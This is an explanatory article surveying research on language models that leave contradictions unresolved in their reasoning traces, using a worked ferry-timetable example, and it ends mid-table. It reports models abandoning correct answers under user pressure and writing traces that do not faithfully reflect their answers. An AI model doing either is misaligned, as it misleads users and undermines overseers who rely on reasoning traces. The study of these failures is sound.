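# Neglect of contradictions in the reasoning of language models and multi-agent systems

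## What does it mean to neglect a contradiction?

Neglect of contradictions is a failure of reasoning in which a language model, or a system built from several of them, reaches a conclusion without resolving a contradiction in the claims that support it. The conclusion may still be right, but at least one of those claims is false, and the reader does not learn which one, or even that the claims conflict.

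A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and so to answer questions. Many current ones are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace may not accurately record how the model arrived at its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms that the model actually used. Researchers can study contradictions in a trace without knowing whether it is faithful. In *AbductionBench*, a collection of tests in which models infer explanations from evidence, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) score contradictions in traces as a feature of the written output and make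 no claim about the hidden computation. Saying that a model "noticed" a contradiction then means only that a sentence in its text mentions it.

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps in a role or on a task, often with tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages and produce a joint result. Often one agent, the aggregator, merges the others' outputs into a single answer. Some systems call it the synthesiser, the lead or the decision-maker. Contradictions can easily disappear during this merging. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) named this failure in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, a study of simulated medical teams.

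### What counts as a contradiction

A claim is one statement in a trace or report that can be true or false. A contradiction is two or more claims that cannot all be true in the same sense and at the same time. The qualification about sense and time comes from Aristotle, who held that nothing can both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contradiction*, 2006).

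This definition covers two forms of opposition that logicians distinguish. "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "The dog is black" and "The dog is white" are contraries. They cannot both be true, but both are false if the dog is brown. Most conflicts over figures and dates are between contraries, so someone repairing the conflict cannot conclude that one figure is right because the other is wrong. Some contradictions arise only when three or more claims are taken together, and comparing claims two at a time would miss them. For example, "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carla" and "Carla is older than Anna" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

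Two contradictory sentences are not a failure when the model is openly correcting itself, which is often a good sign. For example, a model may write that 91 is prime, then write that 91 is 7 times 13 and continue with the corrected claim. Salimi and colleagues therefore measure this behavior separately, with "backtracking" among their measures of step quality and "unresolved contradiction" among their measures of unsupported content.

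A text is also consistent when it reports a disagreement as a disagreement. "Agent A reads the scan as showing a fracture, and agent B reads it as showing none" can be entirely true. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski built a formal system on this observation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes. In his discussive logic, each participant's assertions are true according to that participant, as though each speaker described a separate possible world, so a claim and its negation can both hold in the discussion. But the system does not allow anyone to combine one speaker's "P" and another speaker's "not P" into the single statement "P and not P". An aggregator does this when it drops the speakers' names and lists both readings of the scan as findings.

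Finally, claims that seem contradictory may differ in scope or time, and anyone who overlooks these differences will count contradictions that are not there. "The museum is open" and "The museum is closed" are compatible if one concerns Tuesday and the other Monday. "The train may be late" and "The train may be on time" are also compatible, although they would not be if "will" replaced "may". A proof also does not contradict itself when it assumes a claim only to refute it.

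### One trace, three continuations

Suppose that a user asks whether a traveller can catch the 11:05 ferry. Her train leaves at 9:20 and takes 85 minutes, and the walk from the station to the pier takes 15. A reasoning model writes:

1. The train leaves at 9:20.
2. The journey takes 85 minutes, so the train arrives at 10:45.
3. The walk to the pier takes 15 minutes.
4. The ferry leaves at 11:05.
5. Since the train arrives at 10:55, she reaches the pier at 11:10.

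Steps 2 and 5 give different arrival times for the same train on the same morning. If the conflict goes unnoticed, the model concludes, "She therefore misses the ferry." Nothing in the trace marks where the arrival time changed, and the last inference, from 11:10 to a missed ferry, is sound on its own.

The model may instead mention the conflict without resolving it: "Earlier the arrival time came out as 10:45. Either way the connection is tight, so she misses the ferry." This may help a reader spot the conflict, but the answer still depends on the later arrival time, and the model has given no reason for using that time.

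In a resolved version, the model returns to the two conflicting arrival times: "Earlier the arrival time came out as 10:45. Adding 85 minutes to 9:20 does give 10:45, so 10:55 was a slip. She reaches the pier at 11:00 and catches the ferry." The model identifies the false claim, gives a reason for rejecting it and redoes the step that depended on it, which in this case reverses the answer.

A model can't always resolve a contradiction. If the user had pasted in two timetables, one with the train arriving at 10:45 and the other at 10:55, the model could not have calculated which was current. It could still have reported that the timetables disagree and that the traveller catches the ferry only if the earlier time is right. Noticing, reporting and resolving a contradiction are therefore separate. To count as noticing it, the model must mention it somewhere in the text. To report it, the model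 must write a conclusion that shows the reader the conflict and what depends on it. To resolve it, the model must give reasons for choosing one claim or explain why the claims were compatible.

A contradiction is unresolved here if the text never acknowledges it, corrects it or explains it away. "Acknowledges" leaves some room for judgement, but is best read as requiring the text to state that there is a contradiction, since a traveller who reads only "either way the connection is tight" is no better off than one who reads nothing. Someone who accepts any mention as acknowledgement will find fewer failures in the same text.

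### Where the conflict can lie

The same two arrival times can conflict in five places, and the place determines what an observer has to read to find the conflict.

| Location | Example |
|---|---|
| Among the facts supplied | The user pastes in two timetables, with arrivals at 10:45 and 10:55. |
| Between two steps of one trace | Step 2 has the train arriving at 10:45 and step 5 has it arriving at 10:55. |
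| Between trace and answer | Every step leads to the pier at 11:00, and the answer is that she misses the 11:05 ferry. |
| Between rounds | An agent gives 10:45 in the first round of a discussion and 10:55 in the second, with no new information and no comment. |
| Between agents | Two agents agree that she misses the ferry, one because the train arrives at 10:55, the other because it arrives at 10:45 and the walk takes 25 minutes. |

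The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a count of the agents' answers shows unanimity.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for handling errors in agent software, lists 36 types of error drawn from a review of 55 studies. One type is contradictory reasoning, in which an agent asserts a claim and its negation across steps or turns. The framework lists this separately from conflicts of knowledge and conflicts between agents. It also lists conflicting goals, such as a request for a ticket that is both cheap and fast. These are a different problem, because goals are neither true nor false, so two goals can be hard to satisfy together without contradicting each other.

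Within a single trace, it helps to distinguish conflicts among the steps from conflicts between the steps and the answer. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, found both in short pronoun puzzles that people solve easily. In one, a cleaner "got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt". The model's first step states that the farmer brought the dirt, but its last step concludes that "she" is the cleaner. In another, the steps correctly identify a writer as the author of some romantic novels, but the answer names the writer's admirer.

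Liu and colleagues' term "self-contradictory reasoning" covers more than contradiction as defined above. They mark each step and the final answer as correct or incorrect, and count three patterns: all steps correct with a wrong answer, some step incorrect with a right answer, and two steps that contradict each other. Only the third requires a contradiction among the steps, so their figures measure more than neglect of contradictions. For example, they include cases where a model reasons badly but consistently and happens to answer correctly.

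Some conflicts are in none of the five locations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes a model that answers "no" to each of two logically opposite questions and gives a plausible trace for each answer. Each trace may be free of contradiction, so the conflict is visible only when the two are compared.

An auditor is a person, model or program that reads reasoning text and marks failures without taking part in the task. A consistency check is an explicit step within the task to look for contradictions before anyone accepts the answer. Auditors report two rates. The per-case rate is the share of cases with at least one failure, and the per-audit rate is the share of inspected steps that fail. If an auditor inspects ten cases at four steps each and finds one failing step in each of five cases, the per-case rate is 50 per cent and the per-audit rate is 12.5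 per cent.

### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, the kind that most university courses teach, a contradiction does unlimited damage. Let P be "the train arrives at 10:45", and let Q be any statement whatever, say "the ferry is made of glass". The trace above supplies both P and its negation, and four lines are enough:

1. P. (Step 2 of the trace.)
2. Not P. (Step 5 of the trace, since a train that arrives at 10:55 does not arrive at 10:45.)
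3. P or Q. (From line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either of its parts is.)
4. Q. (From lines 2 and 3: one of the two holds, and it is not P.)

The argument works for any Q, so the same lines would also prove that the ferry is not made of glass. Logicians call this result explosion. The proof is usually named after the twentieth-century American logician C. I. Lewis, although William of Soissons had found it in the twelfth century. Those who reject the result object to line 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that a logic that blocks explosion while keeping line 3 has to give up the rule that derives Q from "P or Q" and "not P". The rule works by eliminating P, which fails here because line 1 states P.

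Explosion is a practical problem for a program that proves theorems from a database, because one hidden inconsistency can generate spurious answers to unrelated queries. A reasoning model that has muddled an arrival time does not go on to conclude that the ferry is made of glass. The philosopher Gilbert Harman explained why people don't do so either. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argued that reasoning is a procedure for revising one's beliefs, whereas the rules of logic describe which statements imply which. A person who sees that her beliefs imply something absurd can drop one of them. She also has no reason to infer idle consequences of her beliefs, such as line 3 of the proof. The same applies to written traces, which contain only the steps that the model writes, because nobody working out a ferry connection has a use for "the train arrives at 10:45 or the ferry is made of glass".

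Tolerating a contradiction has a respectable precedent in science. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbited without radiating energy, but the equations of electromagnetism that formed part of the same theory required them to radiate. Physicists did not conclude from this contradiction that every statement is true, although classical logic permits that inference.

Harman went further and held that it can be reasonable to live with a known contradiction when one lacks the time or ability to resolve it, "while trying to keep it fairly isolated". This would excuse a model that notices a conflict and moves on only if the conflict is kept isolated. In the ferry trace it isn't, because the answer depends directly on one of the two disputed times.

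In such a case, the conclusion loses its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* notes, in discussing the norms of assertion, that if a set of assertions is inconsistent, at least one of them is untrue and the set as a whole cannot serve as evidence. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. A technique that Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 helps to show this by splitting the inconsistent claims into the largest consistent groups and checking what follows from each. Here, the traveller catches the 11:05 ferry in the group that keeps 10:45 but misses it in the group that keeps 10:55, and the trace gives no ground for choosing between them. If the ferry left at 11:30, both groups would lead to the same answer, so the conclusion would still hold despite the contradiction.

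The preface paradox is a reason not to treat every inconsistency as a defect. Someone who writes a carefully researched book has good reason to believe each statement in it, and also good reason to believe that a book of that length contains a mistake somewhere. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet giving up any one of them looks irrational. The paradox is a weak defense of the ferry trace, however. The writer cannot say where the book's mistake is, and a conclusion that relies on two or three of its statements is still well supported. In the trace, the conflict involves two identifiable steps, a simple addition settles it, and the answer depends on the result.

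A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was consistent. Suppose the model had written 10:55 in step 5 and then also allowed five minutes for the walk instead of the fifteen in step 3. It would have put the traveller at the pier at 11:00 and correctly concluded that she catches the 11:05 ferry. The trace would then contain two contradictions, one over the train and one over the walk, but their effects cancel, so a test that scores only final answers would not detect them.

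## How often do models leave contradictions in their own reasoning?

Published rates range from 0.04 to 60 per cent. Much of that variation comes from how each research team defines a failure.

*AbductionBench* provides the closest count of unresolved contradictions, as defined above. Salimi and colleagues ran eight language models on 27 datasets, which include medical diagnosis, murder mysteries and faults in cloud software. The models produced 69,599 responses on the 21 datasets that present all the evidence at once. In some responses the model answered directly, and in the others it wrote out its reasoning first. The team scored the written reasoning for contradictions.

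### Contradictions between steps

A judge model first splits each trace into numbered steps. A judge then marks a step if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. A later step that only adds detail does not count. In the ferry trace above, the judge should mark step 2, because step 5 gives a different arrival time. That makes one unresolved contradiction in five steps. For this measure, the judge sees only the steps, not the question or the final answer, so it cannot count conflicts between the trace and either of them.

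Salimi and colleagues' discussion covers where in a trace contradictions fall but gives no percentage by model or task. Traces that end in a wrong answer contain more contradictions from the first steps, before the model has raised its eventual answer. The team calls this the earliest sign of an eventual error. However, the judge always marks the earlier of the two conflicting claims, so if the last step contradicts the first, the mark falls on the first. Someone reading along as the model writes could not see the contradiction until the later step arrived. The team's chart also scales each measure separately, so it shows which traces contain more contradictions but not how many more.

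The position of the marked steps varies by model. In Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, they cluster between 15 and 20 per cent of the way through the trace. GPT-5.6-Luna has three clusters, at about 15, 35 and 60 per cent. It also hardly ever corrects itself in writing, so it will leave most of its conflicts unresolved. The judge found backtracking in only 1 of 684 traces.

Two of the team's examples suggest what the judge may be marking. In a mystery about a customer stabbed in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote a four-step trace in which the judge found three unresolved contradictions. The trace describes Justin Tanner as a likely suspect, but the model then names somebody else. The second example, about a stolen book, is a less convincing illustration of a contradiction that begins in the first step. The trace starts by stating that the evidence points to a boy called Rusty and interprets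 everything else in that light. The argument is poor, but no two of its sentences plainly conflict. If the judge marked many traces like this one, the measure includes unsupported premises as well as contradictions. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's output by hand but did not systematically measure its accuracy.

*AbductionBench* also tests whether models revise their answers when evidence arrives in instalments. In one dataset, the model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and, after each turn, names the group it thinks is behind a series of cyberattacks. In 78.5 per cent of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Between the first and final turns, the answer went from wrong to correct in only seven episodes and from correct to wrong in two. Since fewer than a fifth of the final answers were correct, at least three quarters of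 the unchanged answers must have been wrong. Revising more often did not by itself improve accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, revised its answer in 48 per cent of episodes and never reached the correct one.

These figures measure failure to revise, which only partly overlaps with neglect of contradictions. A model neglects a contradiction here only if later evidence rules out the group it first named, and the team did not check each item for this. The models also ran with their built-in reasoning off or at its minimum, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length between turns.

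Rates are much higher under a broader definition, as an older study shows. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus, models released between 2022 and 2024, 50 short questions from each of three datasets. They read the responses and counted by hand the three patterns described above, only one of which is a contradiction between steps.

| Model | Rate without worked examples in the prompt | Rate with six worked examples |
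|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28–60% | 18–32% |
| Mistral 7B | 24–48% | 26–50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6–12% | 2–10% |

Each range covers the three datasets. In these runs the model gave its answer first, so the reasoning that followed justified an answer it had already given. A large part of these totals consists of faulty reasoning for correct answers. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 86 per cent of the questions used for the 60 per cent figure, so at least 46 per cent of its responses were both correct and "self-contradictory" in Liu and colleagues' sense.

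### Conflicts between the trace and the answer

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's reasoning trace fails to support its answer when nobody is trying to mislead it. They collected about 66,000 traces from six Llama and Qwen models answering multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They cut the final answer from each trace and asked a judge model which option the remaining text supported. They counted a failure if the judge chose a different option from the model's or found the text inconclusive.

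The failure rate ran from 0.9 to 3.1 per cent in English, depending on the model, and from 8.5 to 13.3 per cent in Korean. The team translated the other languages into English before judging, so translation errors may explain some of that gap. The judge also agreed with human readers on the supported answer in only 62.5 per cent of 24 test cases, and even a much lower error rate could account for a difference of one or two percentage points between models.

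Rates are higher in some tests of AI safety, where evaluators often treat a model's reasoning as evidence of its motives. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used a judge model to compare reasoning with answers in transcripts from three models, and found mismatches in 0 to 26 per cent of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, on multiple-choice questions about the stages of its own training, but its rate on open-ended moral questions was only 1 per cent. These figures include reasoning with too little detail to explain the answer, and Google's interface returned only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, which omit detail by design. The figures are also a poor measure of contradictions between steps, because when Santano planted contradictory reasoning in five test transcripts, the judge labelled none of them contradictory.

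Pressure from a user can make a model's final answer contradict its reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked a model a question and then challenged its answer eight times without offering new evidence. Some challenges expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to experts or to majority opinion, and some suggested a wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsil tissue lies. After a single "Are you sure?", it reasoned to C again, wrote that the answer was C, and then gave D as its final answer.

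To measure this, the team took each question the model first answered correctly and found the first round where its answer became wrong. A judge then read the trace from that round. Qwen3-32B has a thinking mode that can be switched on or off, so the team could compare the same model in both settings.

| Questions | Thinking mode | Answers that flipped | Trace still correct at the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
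| General knowledge (MT-Consistency) | On | 12.0% | 50.7% of 67 flips |
| General knowledge (MT-Consistency) | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% of 179 flips |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% of 40 flips |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% of 82 flips |

The last column gives the share of flipped answers that conflict with their traces, not the share of all answers, and thinking mode made flips much rarer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) similarly found that most reasoning models held on to correct answers under repeated challenge better than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. Multiplying the two columns for the general-knowledge questions gives a conflict between trace and answer in roughly 6 per cent of questions with thinking on and 4 per cent with it off. Thinking mode mostly removed the flips in which the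 trace also supported the new answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that thinking mode causes the gap between trace and answer, since the model and the questions stayed the same. But thinking mode also changes which answers flip, so the 50.7 and 12.8 per cent come from different sets of questions, which weakens the comparison. There is little evidence from other models. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had a correct trace in 52.9 per cent of flips on the academic questions, but there were only 17 flips. The judge's labels are fairly reliable. A second judge, GPT-4o, checked 100 traces that the first had labelled correct despite a wrong answer. It agreed on 86, disagreed on one and found 13 too ambiguous to call, so some of these conflicts are less clear-cut than the tonsil case.

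### Opposite questions, same answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* measures how often models give the same answer to opposite questions, using 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared. In one pair, the first question is whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second is whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres on the first question, but on the second it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

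The research team asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across all similar questions had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points. The less accurate version had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions are meant to separate systematic contradictions from random slips.

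In the current version of the paper, published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, the rates for 15 models range from 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 0.14 per cent and DeepSeek R1 at 0.37. These figures replace the range of 3.2 to 19.6 per cent in earlier versions, because the team has since removed many ambiguous questions, for which giving the same answer twice need not be a contradiction. The team estimates that about 2 per cent of the remaining questions are still ambiguous.

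Even the models with the lowest rates may contradict themselves often. Suppose a model answers one version of a question correctly every time and the other six times in ten. Someone who asks both once will get contradictory answers 40 per cent of the time, but the pair does not count because a 40-point difference in accuracy is too small. Declining to answer also keeps the rate down. For 27.1 per cent of the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the small thinking budget gave no clear answer in at least one of ten attempts. With a much larger budget, that share fell to 6.5 per cent. Contradictory pairs became slightly more common, partly because the model sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" where it had previously declined to answer.

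Models often contradict themselves in the facts they cite. For example, a model may give one release date for a film in the first trace and another in the second, so that each date supports the same answer. Among models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, a median of 52 per cent of those pairs had different facts but the same line of argument.

### Does a contradiction predict a wrong answer?

Contradictions and wrong answers tend to occur together. *AbductionBench* shows this for conflicts between reasoning steps. Its judge of contradictions is not given the correct answer, so hindsight cannot explain the link. Ovalle and colleagues show the same for conflicts between trace and answer. Llama-4-Scout's trace failed to support its answer in 10.9 per cent of the English questions it got wrong, compared with about 1.4 per cent of those it got right. The second figure is calculated from the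 model's accuracy and its overall rate of 2.6 per cent.

Part of that second difference is arithmetic, because when a trace supports one option and the model chooses another, at most one of them can be right. These models answered most questions correctly with traces that supported their answers, so an answer that departs from its trace will usually be wrong. Similarly, a model that gives the same answer to two opposite questions must be wrong on one of them.

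Accuracy and self-contradiction are less regularly related across whole models. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.634 between accuracy and the rate of self-contradictory reasoning across all models and datasets, so more accurate models tended to contradict themselves less. The correlation was not statistically significant within GPT-3.5 or within Mistral 7B. Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate and most consistent model, may therefore account for much of the overall correlation. In the mirrored-question test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broadly similar accuracy, but their rates of contradictory pairs were 1.84 and 0.45 per cent respectively.

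Many right answers also follow flawed reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used several models to find defects of every kind, not only contradictions, in solutions to competition mathematics problems by the model nemotron-3-super. They found an average of 4.86 defects per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. The averages for defects classified as fatal were 2.31 and 0.17. Flaws behind right answers are often minor. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of 237 traces combined a correct answer with some reasoning error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. An error in a trace is therefore a reason to check the answer, but weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

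None of these comparisons shows that contradictions cause wrong answers, because hard problems could produce both. A model that struggles with a problem tends to write more, and a longer trace has more claims that can conflict, as work cited in *Know When to Stop* (2026) points out. The trace lengths in *AbductionBench* fit this explanation. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 per cent of the time when its trace had two steps and 53.1 per cent when it had eight. However, trace length is not linked to every kind of contradiction. In the mirrored-question test, its correlation with contradictory pairs was almost zero (0.009).

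Salimi and colleagues partly allow for difficulty by comparing right and wrong traces within each dataset before averaging. This rules out differences in difficulty between datasets as the explanation, but each dataset still contains easier and harder questions. A stricter test would compare right and wrong responses to the same question. Even then, a misreading early in the trace could produce both the contradiction and the wrong answer. To show that contradictions cause wrong answers, a researcher would have to insert or repair one and let the model continue from there. In a single trace, a reader can sometimes tell whether the contradiction caused the wrong answer by following the steps. In the ferry trace, for example, correcting the arrival time reverses the answer.

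### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The ferry trace, with its two arrival times, also shows how much the counting rules differ. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, counts a contradiction only if both claims still stand in the final content the user receives.

| Counting rule | Result for the ferry trace |
|---|---|
| Salimi and colleagues | One failed step out of five |
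| Liu and colleagues | One failed response out of one |
| Ovalle and colleagues | No failure, because the last step supports the answer |
| Li and colleagues | No conflict, because trace and answer agree |
| *Beyond Correctness* | A failure only if the user's answer includes both arrival times |
| *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* | No result, because the rule needs repeated answers to two opposite questions |

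The totals behind researchers' percentages differ just as much. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that "contradictory states" make up 15.5 per cent of the mismatches between a model's written steps and a signal of its answer inside the network. This is not the percentage of traces that contain a contradiction.

Comparing results across studies can mislead when the studies count different answers. Ovalle and colleagues counted every answer to ordinary English questions, and switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode cut the rate of unsupported answers from 2.2 to 0.9 per cent. Li and colleagues counted only flips, the answers that the model abandoned under pressure, on general-knowledge questions. There, thinking mode raised the share of flips with a correct trace from 12.8 to 50.7 per cent. Thinking mode seems to make the model more consistent in the first study and less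 so in the second, but because the studies cover different answers, the results can both be true.

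## Why do models carry on past a contradiction?

Models asked for an answer seldom check whether the facts they were given are consistent, although they can often find the conflict when asked to look for it. This explanation has the strongest support of those researchers have tested. Experiments also show that models can write down a doubt and then ignore it in their answer. Training that rewards only the final answer makes some models' answers conflict with their reasoning traces more often, but not on every kind of task. A model's internal state may also register contradictions that don't appear in its text, but this remains a conjecture.

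In most of these experiments, researchers plant a contradiction, an error or a gap in the model's input so that they know what there is to detect. A model may carry on past a contradiction between its own steps, like the two arrival times in the ferry trace, for other reasons as well.

### Solving without checking

Tax problems provide the most direct comparison because the same models received the same cases with two different requests. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) started from 91 short US federal income tax cases. In one, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and they file separately, so Alice owes $6,621. The contradicted version adds "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" without removing the statement that they file separately. Another version keeps the fact that Alice had income but omits the amount.

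Each model was prompted to act as an expert tax attorney and return a dollar amount, or null if the facts did not determine one. GPT-5 mini returned null when the income was missing. When an added sentence made the filing statements conflict, it returned $6,621, as if that sentence were not there.

In a separate call, the same model received the same statute, facts and question, but only had to judge whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. It could answer "none" (no defect), "missing" or "contradiction". For Alice's case, GPT-5 mini now answered "contradiction" and named the two filing statements. The table gives the results for all six models, averaged over three runs, on 78 cases with a missing figure and 108 with a contradiction.

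| Model | Figure missing: abstained | Contradiction: abstained | Contradiction: gave the original answer | Contradiction: flagged when asked to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
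| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The first four models solved 89 to 97 per cent of the unaltered cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without reasoning first, solved only 30 and 18 per cent, so they had few correct answers to repeat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also abstained on 16.5 per cent of the unaltered cases, so contradictions don't account for all of its abstentions.

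These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the models cannot recognise such conflicts. Repeating the calculation would not have helped much. If the models had abstained whenever their three solving runs disagreed, the four accurate ones would have caught only 11 to 35 per cent of the contradictions. However, most of the models ran at a setting that suppresses random variation, which makes disagreement less likely. Sadowski and Chudziak also replaced the solver's answer with null whenever the verification call reported a contradiction. Abstention on contradicted cases rose to between 71 and 83 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

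It is less clear which part of the verification request causes the difference. It adds a question about consistency, offers "contradiction" as a possible answer and removes the arithmetic, all at once. The solver's reasoning was also hidden, so a model may have detected the conflict, chosen one filing status without reporting it and returned a number. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing figure halts the calculation, whereas a contradiction leaves a usable value at every step. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the ferry trace, where either arrival time lets the model continue.

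Even when asked to verify, the models flagged some contradictions more often than others. The four accurate models flagged 95 to 97 per cent of the conflicts over filing status, but only 30 to 59 per cent of those between having a child and having no dependents. Some of these misses are reasonable, because a child counts as a dependent in tax law only under certain conditions, so both statements can be true.

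Logic puzzles reveal a similar habit in smaller models. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 models with downloadable weights chains of if-then rules. With letters in place of the team's random names, and without the irrelevant rules that the team added, a puzzle with a contradiction reads:

> If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F. A holds. C is false. Is F true?

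The rules and "A holds" together imply C, which the puzzle also denies. The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. Five small instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length, all scored zero and usually answered "True". Of two larger ones, one also scored zero and the other was right once in 320 attempts. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 per cent, all below the team's 95 per cent threshold for reliability. The length of the chain was not the obstacle, since most of the 16 models followed chains of 128 rules almost perfectly when there was no contradiction.

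These results are harder to interpret than the tax results because a low score may reflect a different reading of the three labels. The prompt had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflict, and "True" is defensible because F does follow from A and the rules. Rescher and Manor's technique, described above, supports "Indeterminate", because F follows if one gives up "C is false" but not if one gives up "A holds". *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), which also adds contradictory facts to a set of rules, counts "False" as the correct answer to every question about an inconsistent set.

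The instruction-tuned models also had little room to write out steps. They could write at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reasoning models had limits of at least 6,144. But a higher limit does not guarantee success, since the reasoning version of Gemma 4 12B scored only 7.5 per cent.

Models also carry on past contradictions in harder problems. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, includes flawed questions that its reviewers rejected, to see whether models point out the flaw. It describes persuasive but wrong solutions to inconsistent or incomplete problems as a common failure at that level.

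### Noticing without recovering

Models often express doubt about a defective problem without being asked to check it and still carry on, so a failure to notice defects does not fully explain their behaviour. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from school mathematics problems and checked each step of the traces for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. Such doubts appeared in 95.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's traces, on average at the second step, but the model identified the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the number, in only 16.5 per cent. Another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, expressed doubt every time and abstained in 16 per cent. Asked "What is the value of a?" with no further information, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

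A passing doubt is weak evidence that a model has noticed a defect, because reasoning models also hesitate on solvable problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" 3.5 times per solvable problem, compared with 14.4 times when a number was missing. The models did much better when the defect was blatant. If a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils, DeepSeek-R1 abstained 84.3 per cent of the time. These rates are for missing premises and do not carry over to contradictions, because the tax study shows that models can treat the two very differently.

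Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested separately whether models recognize unhelpful reasoning and whether they recover from it. They used five versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To test recognition, they showed a model a question and a piece of reasoning and asked, for example, whether the reasoning addressed that question. To test recovery, they placed the same piece at the start of the model's own reasoning trace and let the model continue. For example, the trace for a polynomial problem might begin with a discussion of photosynthesis.

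The larger models recognised irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly, but their accuracy dropped sharply when it appeared in their own traces. In the worst case across all types of unhelpful reasoning, the models lost 92 per cent of their original accuracy. With short irrelevant openings, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The team read 30 of the largest model's failures after these openings, and in 28 of them the model kept working in the style of the irrelevant problem.

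This is good evidence that recognition does not guarantee recovery, but it applies mainly to irrelevant reasoning. When the inserted reasoning addressed the right question but contained a mistake, the models were poor at recognising the mistake, so their failure to recover is unsurprising. Yang and colleagues did not test contradictions as a separate type. A ten-minute discrepancy between two arrival times is probably harder to notice than a stray passage on photosynthesis, but easier to notice than a subtle algebraic error.

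In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning for a calculation, changed digits in its stated result and gave it to models as "your previous thought". They call a model's adoption of the altered result "compromising thought". One calculation was 38,697,082 times 4,133,991, which is 159,973,388,714,262, but the altered text gave 159,973,389,714,262. In its new response, the model worked correctly up to the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 plus 38,697,082, and then wrote the altered number as the sum, which contradicted its own correct steps.

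Cui and colleagues scored each response by how many of the altered digits the model adopted. When only one digit was altered, a response scored 1 if the model adopted that digit and 0.5 if it did not.

| Model | Average score on word problems |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 |
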